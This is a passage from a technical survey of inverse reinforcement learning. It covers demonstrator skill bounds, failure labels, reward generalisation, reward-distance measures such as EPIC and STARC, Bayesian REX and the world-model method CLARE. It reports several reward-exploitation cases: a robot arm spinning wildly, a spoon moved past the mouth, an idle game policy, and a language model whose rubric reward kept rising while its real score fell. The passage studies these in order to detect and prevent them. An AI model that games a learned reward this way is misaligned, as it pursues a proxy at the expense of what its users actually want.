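Under $r'$, the demonstrator's loss is within $\delta$ of their bound. Under $\tilde r$, they trail the optimal policy by at least as much as before, and the optimal policy itself now loses more than $\delta$. Their total loss therefore exceeds $\epsilon_k$, which excludes $\tilde r$. (The theorem has a strict inequality in place of $\ge$. That version fails for any reward given only for something the optimal policy never does, but the proof needs only the version here.)

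This guarantee seems to need a near-optimal demonstrator as well as enough coverage, although Kim and colleagues say that coverage is enough. Suppose a reward is flat except for a small bonus for something the optimal policy never does. If a policy that ignores the bonus loses no more than the smallest bound, this reward is always feasible. The optimal policy ignores the bonus and loses that amount, so the error cannot fall below the smallest bound, however many demonstrators there are. The exception is when the bonus is for something that is hard to do often. The demonstrators can all behave quite differently from the optimal policy, but at least one of them must lose very little.

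### When the majority is wrong

Kim and colleagues prove that maximum entropy and ranking methods can keep a large error in cases where their own method's error vanishes. Their maximum entropy case can be illustrated by a choice between tea and coffee, where tea is better. One person picks tea 99% of the time and has a bound of 0.01. Many others always pick coffee and have a bound of 1, which excludes nothing. The tea drinker's bound means that coffee can be better by at most about 0.01, however many coffee drinkers there are. A maximum entropy method adds up the evidence from everyone, so with enough coffee drinkers it will infer that coffee is much better.

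The proof requires the method to give everyone a positive $\beta$, fixed in advance. A method that set $\beta=0$ for people whose demonstrations might be uninformative would ignore the coffee drinkers and avoid the problem.

The example for ranking methods has three options. One demonstrator always picks the best option, two almost always pick the second-best, and one always picks the third. The method is given only the comparisons that rank each of the first three demonstrators above the last. Two of these favour the second-best option and one favours the best, so the fitted reward goes entirely to the second-best. Adding the two comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two who favour the second-best option is enough to correct this. The example therefore shows a problem with incomplete rankings more than with T-REX, which normally uses a complete one.

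### Portals and arithmetic

In the first experiment, simulated demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. In one version, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, a different one for each. Every demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories and had a bound of 0.1. The table shows how much the optimal policy would lose under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

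| What the demonstrators knew | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| More and more portals | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| More and more portals | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The 0.043 result is the most impressive because nobody in that dataset knew more than one portal. It is also below the bound of 0.1, so both the bounds and the rule for choosing a reward from the set must have contributed. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged maximum entropy, which had to use $\beta=1$ for everyone even though the mistakes came from ignorance, not noise.

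The second experiment trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer called up to five tools in sequence, such as "add" or "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the other four. The model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool 63.7% of the time when trained on one demonstrator and 75.2% when trained on all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

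The result here probably depended on the baseline policy, which wrote "unknown" every time. Under a reward that favours "unknown" in place of every tool, each demonstrator would be wrong about one tool instead of four, so the bounds exclude this reward less easily than the true one. But the baseline in effect identified which parts of the demonstrations were mistakes, and maximum entropy did not have this information.

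### Who supplies the bounds?

The method requires a bound on how much each demonstrator loses under a reward that is not yet known, a limitation Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They set the bound to 0.1 for every demonstrator in both experiments and did not test what happens when a bound is wrong.

In the breakfast example, if both bounds are 0.5, they exclude nothing, and the baseline leaves open whether tea, toast, or both matter. If both are 0.1, the true reward is no longer feasible. The observer still prefers tea and toast, but infers that tea beats coffee by about 0.2 instead of 0.5. The worst case is mistaking a flawed demonstrator for an expert. If Ann's bound is 0, toast cannot be worth more than cereal, so her mistake becomes part of the inferred goal.

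The observer can't tell from the constraints alone that the bounds are wrong, because a flat reward satisfies any set of bounds, even if they are all zero, so the constraints never contradict each other. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. This is sensible if performance can be measured independently, such as by checking whether an arithmetic answer is correct. For most human preferences, measuring performance would itself require knowing the reward.

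Sometimes an observer can calculate a bound from what they know about the person. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive one for someone who pursues the right reward with the wrong discount factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the person's loss in return is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\gamma-\gamma'|}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')},$$

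where $\gamma$ is the right discount factor and $\gamma'$ the person's own. With 0.9 and 0.91 this comes to about 2.2. With 0.9 and 0.95 it comes to 20, which is useless because no return can exceed 10. They derive a similar bound for someone who is wrong about the dynamics.

### Adding worse experts to a perfect one

Poiani and colleagues study an easier problem, in which the observer sees an optimal expert as well as flawed ones. The optimal expert shows which actions are best but not how bad the others are. In the corridor, the optimal expert's behavior fits a penalty of either 1.71 or 50 for going back from cell 2. Suppose a second person turns back half the time in cell 2 and otherwise presses "right", and that their return is at most 1.5 below the optimal expert's wherever they start. Starting from cell 2, the discounted number of times they turn back averages 0.84. Each of these mistakes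 therefore loses them at most $1.5/0.84\approx1.8$.

The same calculation works for any action that a flawed expert takes and the optimal expert never takes. A second expert who never turns back reveals nothing about the penalty for turning back. The most informative flawed expert therefore behaves very differently from the optimal one but performs almost as well.

This extra information requires more data. Poiani and colleagues prove that in the hardest cases, the number of samples needed from the flawed experts rises steeply as their rarest actions become rarer, because calculating the limit on the penalty involves dividing by that small, uncertain frequency. Their algorithm also assumes that the observer can ask what each expert would do in any state, which is realistic for a simulated expert but much less so for a person.

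### Estimating skill from the data

If nobody can supply the bounds, a method might estimate each person's skill while it learns the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) introduces IRLEED, which does this. It assumes that demonstrator $i$ pursues $r+b_i$, where $r$ is the shared reward and $b_i$ is a personal bias, and acts on it with precision $\beta_i$.

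Training compares each person's demonstrations with the behaviour the model predicts for them. It adjusts $b_i$ to reduce the difference for that person, and $r$ to reduce the differences across everybody, giving more weight to precise demonstrators. If the predicted behaviour earns more than the person's demonstrations under the reward estimated for that person, training lowers their $\beta_i$.

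In a simulated grid with five demonstrators, IRLEED earned 30.3% more reward on average than maximum entropy IRL. In Lunar Lander, with three demonstrators who were both noisy and biased, it reached 1.28 times the best demonstrator's score, while a maximum entropy method that treated all three as one person reached 0.68 times that score.

The results were weaker with real people. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined games of Space Invaders and Q*bert played by a trained program with games played by skilled humans. IRLEED scored 910 on Space Invaders and 9,336 on Q*bert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for the method that did not distinguish between the sources. But the program's games averaged 1,285 and 14,760, and the humans' averaged more. The task was difficult partly because the human recordings had different colours and timing.

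The deeper problem is that the data depend only on the sum $r+b_i$. If we add a taste for cereal to the shared reward and subtract it from everyone's bias, the predictions do not change, so Beliaev and Pedarsani do not guarantee that IRLEED finds the true reward. In their larger experiments they penalise large biases, which pulls the shared reward towards the average of what the demonstrators seem to want. This works if biases cancel out across people, as they tended to in the grid, where the simulated biases were random with an average of zero. If everyone has the same bias, the shared reward will include it. IRLEED would also do badly on Ann and Ben, whose apparent tastes average out to indifference.

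### Labelled failures

Labeling an attempt as failed gives only a very coarse ranking, but it excludes rewards that upper bounds on an expert's loss cannot. Poiani and colleagues note that their theory also works when the observer knows that an expert loses at least a certain amount. A single lower bound of this kind eliminates the flat reward, under which nobody loses anything.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) points out that failed demonstrations are often easy to get, because people produce them when learning by trial and error, and failing on purpose can be easier than succeeding. The method extends maximum causal entropy IRL to look for a reward whose policy matches the features of the successful demonstrations and differs from those of the failed ones. In tests on simulated and real robots, it learned faster and generalised better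 than the version that used only successes, especially when there were few of them.

Later methods use failures in other ways. *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) turns them into linear constraints on the reward. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, train a discriminator that rewards behaviour for differing from past failures. A failure label still doesn't identify which part of an attempt went wrong. If someone makes tea well and then drops the cup, a learner with few other examples may wrongly treat making the tea as the mistake.

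### Watching someone learn

All of these methods treat each demonstrator's policy as fixed. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found that a demonstrator who is still learning can reveal more than one who knows the task but acts noisily.

In the simplest example, a person can press one of two buttons, and each gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A beginner who doesn't know the odds can reveal a preference through how they respond to each outcome. If they get an apple and press the same button again, they probably like apples, and if they switch, they probably wanted a banana.

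Watching a demonstrator learn can even resolve some of the ambiguity from potential shaping. Giles and Chan built a small environment with four rewards that all lead an experienced demonstrator to behave identically. After 500 trajectories from a learner with $\beta=5$, the observer was almost certain of the true reward. The corridor shows why. Someone who knows the corridor behaves the same under reward A, which pays for being in cell 3, and reward C, which penalises pressing "left". A beginner under reward C starts avoiding "left" as soon as they are penalised for it, whereas under reward A they wander aimlessly until they first reach cell 3.

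In a 5-by-5 grid with 25 possible rewards, learners revealed more about the reward than experienced demonstrators when both were fairly noisy ($\beta=2$), but less when both were precise ($\beta=10$). In small random environments, a single trajectory from a learner revealed less than one from an experienced demonstrator, but the learner's whole series revealed more because the learner reacted to many different experiences.

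The advantage depends on correctly modelling whether the demonstrator is still learning. In the grid task with noisy demonstrators, when the observer assumed that a learner already knew the task, 181 trajectories raised the probability of the true reward only slightly above its starting value of 4%. Mistaking an experienced demonstrator for a learner was about as harmful. Getting the details of the learning wrong mattered less. Giles and Chan varied a setting, from 0 to 1, that controls how far ahead a learner looks when judging what an action led to. When the learner's actual setting was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed setting from 0 to 0.8.

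These learners were all simulated. They began with no expectations and updated them by a simple rule after each trajectory. The observer knew their starting point and the rule, and saw every outcome. A real beginner arrives with expectations from other tasks and may change their behaviour because they are bored or curious, so an observer who attributes every change to the last reward would misread them.

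## When does a learned reward fail outside the demonstrated states?

Suppose someone ranks three trajectories from worst to best, each described by its progress and duration: (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Rewarding progress gives returns of 1, 2 and 3, and so does rewarding duration, so T-REX's ranking loss is the same for both rewards. But on two new trajectories, the progress reward gives a higher return to (5, 1), which gets far quickly, while the duration reward gives a higher return to (1, 5), which takes a long time and makes little progress.

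A reward that gives progress a weight of $w$ and duration a weight of $1-w$ fits the ranking equally well for any $w$, even a negative $w$, which penalises progress. More trajectories like (4, 4) would not help determine $w$, but a single comparison between (2, 1) and (1, 2) would at least show whether progress or duration matters more. T-REX's reward in Pong, which favoured long games without a clear winner, looks like a mistake of this kind.

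*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar test with words. A reward model had to pick the odd one out of five foods, but its training examples all came from one category, such as four fruits and one other food. The rule "pick whatever isn't a fruit" fits those examples perfectly. On other categories, the model often did no better than chance (20%). A model that also trained on unlabelled examples from the new category learned the correct rule.

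### Why optimisation finds the errors

Occasional errors in a learned reward matter more when a machine optimises the reward than when it encounters new trajectories at random. Optimisation searches for the trajectory with the highest predicted return, and a prediction can be high either because the trajectory is good or because the reward overestimates it. Suppose 1,000 trajectories are equally good, and the errors in their predicted returns are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The trajectory with the highest prediction will be overestimated by about 3.2 on average. Searching through more trajectories increases the expected overestimate.

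The errors also tend to be largest where there are few data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes exploitation of a learned reward as a distribution shift, in which optimisation leads the policy into regions where the training data hardly constrain the reward.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model on medical questions with a reward based on written marking criteria. On harder questions from a different set, the reward and the real score it stood in for rose together at first. After about 240 training steps, the real score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the reward kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the gap between them had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar test on science questions, the real score fell 22 points from its peak. These rewards came from marking criteria rather than demonstrations, but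 a learner that optimises any imperfect reward faces the same danger.

### Rewards that are high only near the demonstrations

Maximum entropy IRL adjusts the reward to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the current policy's, but the reward can do this without rising gradually towards the goal.

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem in *BC-IRL* with a point that moves across a plane to a goal in the centre. They gave the learner four demonstrations of five steps each. Adversarial IRL learned a reward in the shape of an X, high along the four demonstrated paths and low everywhere else. A new policy that starts between the arms of the X gets almost no guidance on which way to go.

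Their alternative judges a reward by the policy it produces. It repeats three steps:

1. Improve the current policy slightly by reinforcement learning on the current reward.
2. Measure how far the improved policy's actions are from the expert's, in the states the expert visited.
3. Change the reward in the direction that would have made this difference smaller.

If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy and $\psi$ for those of the reward, the first two steps are

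$$\theta'(\psi)=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_\psi(\theta),\qquad L(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{expert}}\Big[\big(\pi_{\theta'(\psi)}(s)-a\big)^2\Big],$$

where $J_\psi$ is the policy's expected return under the learned reward and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The third step works out how $L$ depends on $\psi$ through the policy update. The policy explores as it learns, so the reward has to provide useful guidance in states that the expert never visited. In the point task, BC-IRL learned a reward that rises smoothly towards the goal from every side.

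Szot and colleagues trained new policies from starting positions outside the demonstrations. With BC-IRL's reward, the policies ended at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.53 for adversarial IRL and 0.36 for an exact version of maximum entropy IRL, although the last two varied greatly between runs. Training the policy for three times as long with adversarial IRL's reward reduced the distance to 0.08. That reward was highest in roughly the right place, so the problem was mostly that the policy took a long time to find it. This is a milder failure than rewarding duration instead of progress, which more training would make worse.

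Another experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a given point. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a cube with sides of 0.2 metres, and the tests used larger cubes. For the two IRL methods, the table gives the success rate of a new policy trained on the learned reward.

| Side of the cube in the test | BC-IRL | Adversarial IRL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 86% |
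| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 35% |

In the largest cube, of which the original fills only 5%, adversarial IRL's reward was no better than copying the expert's actions. BC-IRL's advantage is large, but every task was to reach a point, and the demonstrators were good at it. BC-IRL is still designed to reproduce the demonstrator's actions, so its reward would probably reproduce a poor demonstrator's mistakes too.

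### Learning from the wrong feature

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studied rewards learned from comparisons between trajectories, as in T-REX. In its three main simulated tasks, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target (Reacher), a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. The trajectories came from a trained policy with different amounts of random noise, and the true reward determined which trajectory in each pair was better.

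Tien and colleagues gave the reward network all the inputs needed to compute the true reward, along with irrelevant features such as the robot's joint angles. They tested the network on 1,770 comparisons between new trajectories produced in the same way. They then trained a policy on the learned reward and measured how often the policy succeeded.

| Task | Accuracy with 780 comparisons | Accuracy with 52,326 | Success with 780 | Success with 52,326 | Success with the true reward |
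|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 93.9% | 96.6% | 4% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 89.1% | 97.6% | 6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 86.9% | 92.8% | 0% | 1% | 97% |

The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, higher speed was associated with slightly higher reward, but the arm spun far faster than anything in those data. Under the learned reward, this policy had a return of 45.0, while the policy trained on the true reward had a return of only 3.4. The problem therefore came from the learned reward rather than from a failure of reinforcement learning to optimize it.

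The feeding robot made a subtler mistake by moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Nearly every training trajectory approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward rose as the spoon moved backwards and kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth. The spoon's position relative to the mouth matters in this task, but the network had learned the wrong relationship between that position and the reward. Removing irrelevant features from the input therefore did not help, although it greatly improved the results on Reacher.

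### What more data fixed

More comparisons helped a lot on the feeding task and very little on the scratching task. On Reacher, success rose slightly, but the policy's average return under the true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. All of the comparisons came from the same kind of trajectory, so adding more hardly changed which behaviour the data covered. For a simulated running robot, however, the reward learned from enough comparisons correctly scored the good policy above the poor one. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

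Errors in the comparisons made the problem worse. When the noisy simulated judge mislabelled just under 3% of pairs, more data seemed to lower performance, even though the proportion of errors stayed about the same. Larger networks did not reliably help either. For scratching, an extra input indicating whether the robot had just performed a proper scratch helped most. The network already had all the information needed to infer this, but had not learned to.

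Tien and colleagues also tried two ways of dealing with the shift directly. The first penalised the policy for leaving the states in the training data, but the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well. The second repeatedly added comparisons involving trajectories from the newest policy and retrained both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward still predicted comparisons well, but the policy still performed poorly. The result is discouraging for this widely recommended remedy, though the researchers call the experiment preliminary and added only ten trajectories per round.

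A person could instead explain why they prefer one trajectory to another. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that must pick up a box big enough for some toys. If the large box is always red and the small one always blue, a preference for red boxes fits the comparisons as well as a preference for large ones. In their method, the person gives a short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box", and a language model turns it into a direction in the network's internal representation of trajectories. The method then splits each trajectory's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder, and trains the network so that the first part explains the preference. In the stricter of two versions, the remainder must contribute equally to both trajectories.

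In one experiment, the size and colour of the boxes were correlated in training, and the colours were swapped in testing. Under such shifts, adding people's reasons made the learned reward up to 1.5 times as accurate. On new robot tasks, the resulting policies performed up to twice as well. In the opening example, the reason "because it got further" would show that the reward should depend on progress rather than duration. The method depends on people knowing and giving their real reasons.

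More varied training data can help a reward model generalize, but perhaps only across the kind of variation the data contain. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tests a reward model that predicts whether a language model will succeed at a task. Training on attempts by two language models instead of one raised its score on an unseen language model from 0.795 to 0.835, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On unseen sets of tasks, it did no better than an untrained network, however many sets it had trained on.

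*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) covers more states by combining demonstrations from people who want different things. The environment stays the same, unlike in the work of Villin and colleagues, who varied the dynamics. The method assumes that everyone's reward is a mixture of a few shared components. It can then estimate a person's mixture from the states they visit, and use other people's behaviour to estimate how much reward each component gives in the states they don't. In experiments, the method recovered a person's rewards even in states that the person had not visited. The assumption fails if someone cares about something that nobody else cares about.

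### Checking a reward before using it

Accuracy on held-out comparisons can be a misleading check on a learned reward because those comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data. In one of Tien and colleagues' tests, a reward with 99.5% accuracy led to a worse policy than one with 98.5%.

In some settings, a reward's accuracy still helps predict how good the resulting policy will be. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that more accurate rewards generally led to better policies in four simulated control tasks. *RoboReward* (2026) found the same in simulation and on real robots, although the 22 reward models it tested were much better with some robots and scenes than with others. Accuracy is probably a better guide when the test covers the behaviour that the policy will learn, but that behaviour is hard to know in advance.

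Another way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch how the policy behaves. This takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may mean only that the training failed. A good result can also be misleading. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a machine that has learned to rank A first, C second and B third. The machine behaves perfectly until A becomes unavailable, and then it chooses C even though the user would prefer B.

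Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the reward functions directly. Their distance, *EPIC*, first removes any potential shaping by replacing each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions. Two rewards that differ only by shaping become identical. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect disagreement, and rescaling a reward does not affect it.

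The distance depends heavily on the choice of transitions. The same correlation formula, applied to whole trajectories, gives a distance of 0 between progress and duration on the three ranked trajectories. Adding the trajectories (5, 1) and (1, 5) raises the distance to 0.85.

Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a reward they called Mirage. It matches the true reward in a small maze except at one remote spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward is 0.00005 when measured on an expert's transitions and 0.017 on those of a random policy. The distance is 0.397 on transitions from a mixture of the two policies, which gets around a wall and then strays from the goal. A policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

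In the same maze, the reward learned by adversarial IRL had a distance of 0.572 from the true reward, measured on random transitions. The policy trained alongside this reward reached a return of −5.4, but a new policy trained on the finished reward reached only −27.3. A reward learned from comparisons did much better, with a distance of 0.069 and a return of −5.6. It also worked after the wall had moved, so a reward can be accurate and also transfer well in a simple task.

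Tien and colleagues found that EPIC distance could rank two learned rewards differently depending on which transitions it was computed on. In the feeding task, a reward learned from noisy comparisons was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect comparisons when the distance was computed on transitions from the reward's training data (0.136 against 0.165). It was further away when the distance was computed on transitions that policies generated while learning (0.164 against 0.130).

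*STARC*, the family of distances behind Skalse and Abate's results on ambiguity and misspecification, takes the dynamics into account. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, first put each reward into a standard form. One option is

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value of each state under any fixed policy $\pi$, such as pressing buttons at random. This removes both potential shaping and S′-redistribution. STARC then scales the two results to the same size and measures the distance between them. With this standard form and a scale from 0 to 1, rewards A and C are at distance 0 in the original corridor and 0.98 after the button swap. The distance therefore has to use the dynamics of the environment where the machine will act.

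Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance between two reward functions guarantees a small worst-case loss, relative to the range of possible returns, and that a large distance means some policy choice will lead to a large loss. EPIC does not give either guarantee in this form. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

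EPIC and STARC distances are both harder to calculate in large environments. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing EPIC exactly requires every transition, so larger problems need approximations. When Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC from samples in Reacher, the estimated distance between a reward and its shaped version was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2, though the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked four alternative rewards in the right order.

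A bigger obstacle outside laboratories is that both methods need the true reward for comparison, and nobody knows a real person's true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with one another and trusting the largest group that agrees. This could expose an unstable method, but rewards learned from the same data may agree because they share the same error.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

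A more cautious learner can keep every reward that fits the data reasonably well and prefer a policy that does acceptably under nearly all of them. In the opening example, suppose every $w$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The trajectory (5, 1) has a return of $1+4w$, which averages 3 but has a 5% chance of being below 1.2. The trajectory (3, 3) has a return of 3 whatever $w$ is, so a cautious learner chooses it. If only progress matters, its return is 2 lower than that of (5, 1).

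Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, apply this idea to Atari games with a version of T-REX called *Bayesian REX*. They first train a network to summarise each game screen as 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$, and then freeze it. The reward is a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(s)$. The method generates many sets of weights, in proportion to how probable the ranking makes them:

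$$P(w\mid\text{ranking})\;\propto\;P(w)\,P(\text{ranking}\mid w),$$

where $P(w)$ is how probable the weights were beforehand and T-REX's formula supplies the last factor. To judge a policy, the method computes the policy's average feature totals once and multiplies them by every set of weights. This gives a whole range of possible returns. The value that 95% of them exceed is a *high-confidence performance bound*.

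In Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues compared a policy that played fairly well with one that did nothing. The idle policy scored no points but kept the game going for 99,994 steps, and the learned reward functions gave a small reward for each step.

| Game | Policy | Real score | Average predicted return | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Fairly good | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider | Idle | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557 |
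| Breakout | Very good | 401 | 98.2 | −370 |
| Breakout | Idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, two more rankings | Very good | 401 | 606.8 | 289 |
| Breakout, two more rankings | Idle | 0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

In Beam Rider, the average favoured the idle policy, and the bound revealed the problem. In Breakout, however, the bound was much worse for the very good policy than for the idle one. No demonstration had scored more than 32, so the ranking contained little evidence about whether breaking the upper bricks was good. The bound cannot distinguish a policy that exploits the learned reward from one that has surpassed the demonstrators, because both do things nobody demonstrated. Someone then had to rank one game from each policy, and those two extra rankings were enough to correct both bounds. Such bounds seem most useful for identifying behaviour that a person should check before the machine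 relies on it.

The bounds are in units of the learned reward, so they are useful for comparing policies but do not guarantee any particular score. They also depend on the assumed ranking model and the 64 features. If the features omit something important, every candidate reward will omit it too, and the bound may be falsely reassuring.

Brown's (2020) dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes how much computation is needed without such shortcuts. An earlier version of the bound needed only a few unranked demonstrations, but it required solving a reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward, which takes more than ten hours on a graphics processor for an Atari game. Once the features are ready, Bayesian REX produces 100,000 candidates in about five minutes on a laptop. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*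 relaxes the restriction to a single layer of weights by tracking uncertainty about the whole network along a small number of directions in which its parameters can vary.

Brown also develops two ways to act on the uncertainty. One is to optimise a policy to balance its average return against its return under the worst plausible rewards. The other is to ask the demonstrator for help where the current policy risks the greatest loss. CLARE instead lowers the learned reward where data are sparse, using a learned dynamics model.

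## What do world models add, and what new errors do they bring?

In the corridor, the observer knows where each button leads. A robot in a kitchen has to learn what its actions do from experience, and a computer with only an archive of past driving has to learn the effects of driving actions from that archive. A learned model that predicts what happens after an action is called a *world model*.

With a world model, a learner can try out a policy in simulation, including in states that no demonstration covered. If the inputs are images, the model can compress each one into a short list of numbers, and the learner can fit the reward to those numbers instead of to pixels. The learner can also use the model to plan, by comparing the predicted rewards of many action sequences before it acts.

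But the model's predictions can be wrong. Suppose nobody in the data ever pressed "left" in cell 1, and the model predicts that doing so leads to cell 3, as if the corridor were a loop. The machine has learned the right reward, 1 per step in cell 3. According to the model, pressing "left" at the start earns 9, while walking through cell 2 earns only 8.1. So the machine presses "left" at every step, hits the wall each time, and earns nothing.

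A demonstrator can make the same mistake. If they think the corridor is a loop, they will also stand in cell 1 pressing "left", and an observer who knows the real layout will infer that they like cell 1. The inferred reward can therefore be wrong because of errors in either the learner's or the demonstrator's model of the world.

### Lowering the reward on simulated states

Yue and colleagues designed CLARE for offline IRL. It trains its world model on a fixed dataset that contains some expert behaviour and some more varied, lower-quality behaviour. The model can generate states that could never occur, such as a robot with its foot inside the floor, and *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* notes that it is not clear in advance what reward such states should get. CLARE lowers the reward for these states.

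It alternates between improving a policy inside the model and changing the reward $r$ to reduce this loss:

$$L(r)=Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[r(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\beta(s,a)\,r(s,a)]+Z\,\psi(r).$$

- The first term is the average reward that the current policy collects in the model. Reducing the loss lowers the reward there.
- The expert term has a minus sign, so reducing the loss raises the reward of what the expert did.
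- The data term raises or lowers the reward of each recorded state and action, depending on the weight $\beta(s,a)$. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in Boltzmann rationality.)
- The function $\psi(r)$ penalises large rewards, and $Z$, which is 1 plus the average weight, keeps the increases and decreases in balance.

If every weight is zero, this is ordinary maximum entropy IRL inside a learned model. The weights depend on the model's uncertainty. To measure it, Yue and colleagues train several networks that each predict a range of possible next states, and take the widest range. Where the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the weight exactly cancels the increase in reward that the expert's data would otherwise get. CLARE then shares the cancelled amount equally among all the recorded states and actions below the threshold. So if the model is uncertain about a fifth of the expert's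 data, a fifth of the total increase goes to whatever the model predicts well, including the actions of weak demonstrators.

Yue and colleagues also bound how far the learned policy $\pi$ can fall short of the expert's policy $\pi_E$. For rewards between −1 and 1,

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(T,\hat T)\big]+2D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat\rho_\pi,\tilde\rho_E)+2D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\tilde\rho_E,\rho_E).$$

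Here $J$ is the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which puts it on the same scale as a one-step reward. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The first term is the error of the model $\hat T$ relative to the true dynamics $T$, averaged over the states and actions the policy visits in the model. The other terms measure how much the policy's behaviour in the model differs from the recorded expert data, and how much those data differ from the expert's typical behaviour.

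With $\gamma=0.9$, an average model error of 1% contributes 0.18 to the bound. With $\gamma=0.99$, it contributes 1.98. Since the largest possible gap is 2, the guarantee is almost useless in that case, even if the other two terms are zero. The bound also compares the learner with the expert, not with the best possible policy, so it does not guarantee any improvement on a flawed expert.

The experimental results are more encouraging than the bound. Yue and colleagues used four simulated robots and datasets of 10,000 recorded steps, which were either all expert data or an even mix of expert and worse data.

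| Robot | Expert's score | CLARE, all expert | CLARE, half mediocre | CLARE, half random | Behavioural cloning, all expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 5,010 | 4,991 | 3,613 | 2,874 | 1,666 |
| Hopper | 3,603 | 2,605 | 2,135 | 1,892 | 1,436 |
| Ant | 5,173 | 3,940 | 3,879 | 1,960 | 1,798 |
| Cheetah | 10,749 | 4,975 | 4,889 | 1,114 | 242 |

CLARE scored highest in 11 of the 12 combinations of robot and dataset. A simpler method, which put a standard model-based learner inside maximum entropy IRL, scored between −525 and 114, so a world model is not enough by itself.

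For three of the robots, the scores with mediocre data are close to those of the mediocre behaviour itself (3,496 for Walker, 3,969 for Ant and 4,668 for the cheetah). This fits another theorem from Yue and colleagues, which shows that CLARE looks for a policy close to a weighted mixture of the expert data and all the data. With larger datasets, CLARE reached the expert's level on every robot. The best uncertainty threshold varied between tasks, and Yue and colleagues tuned it. Someone with only a fixed dataset would find this tuning hard, because they couldn't try out the resulting policies.

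### A robot that learns its model by practising

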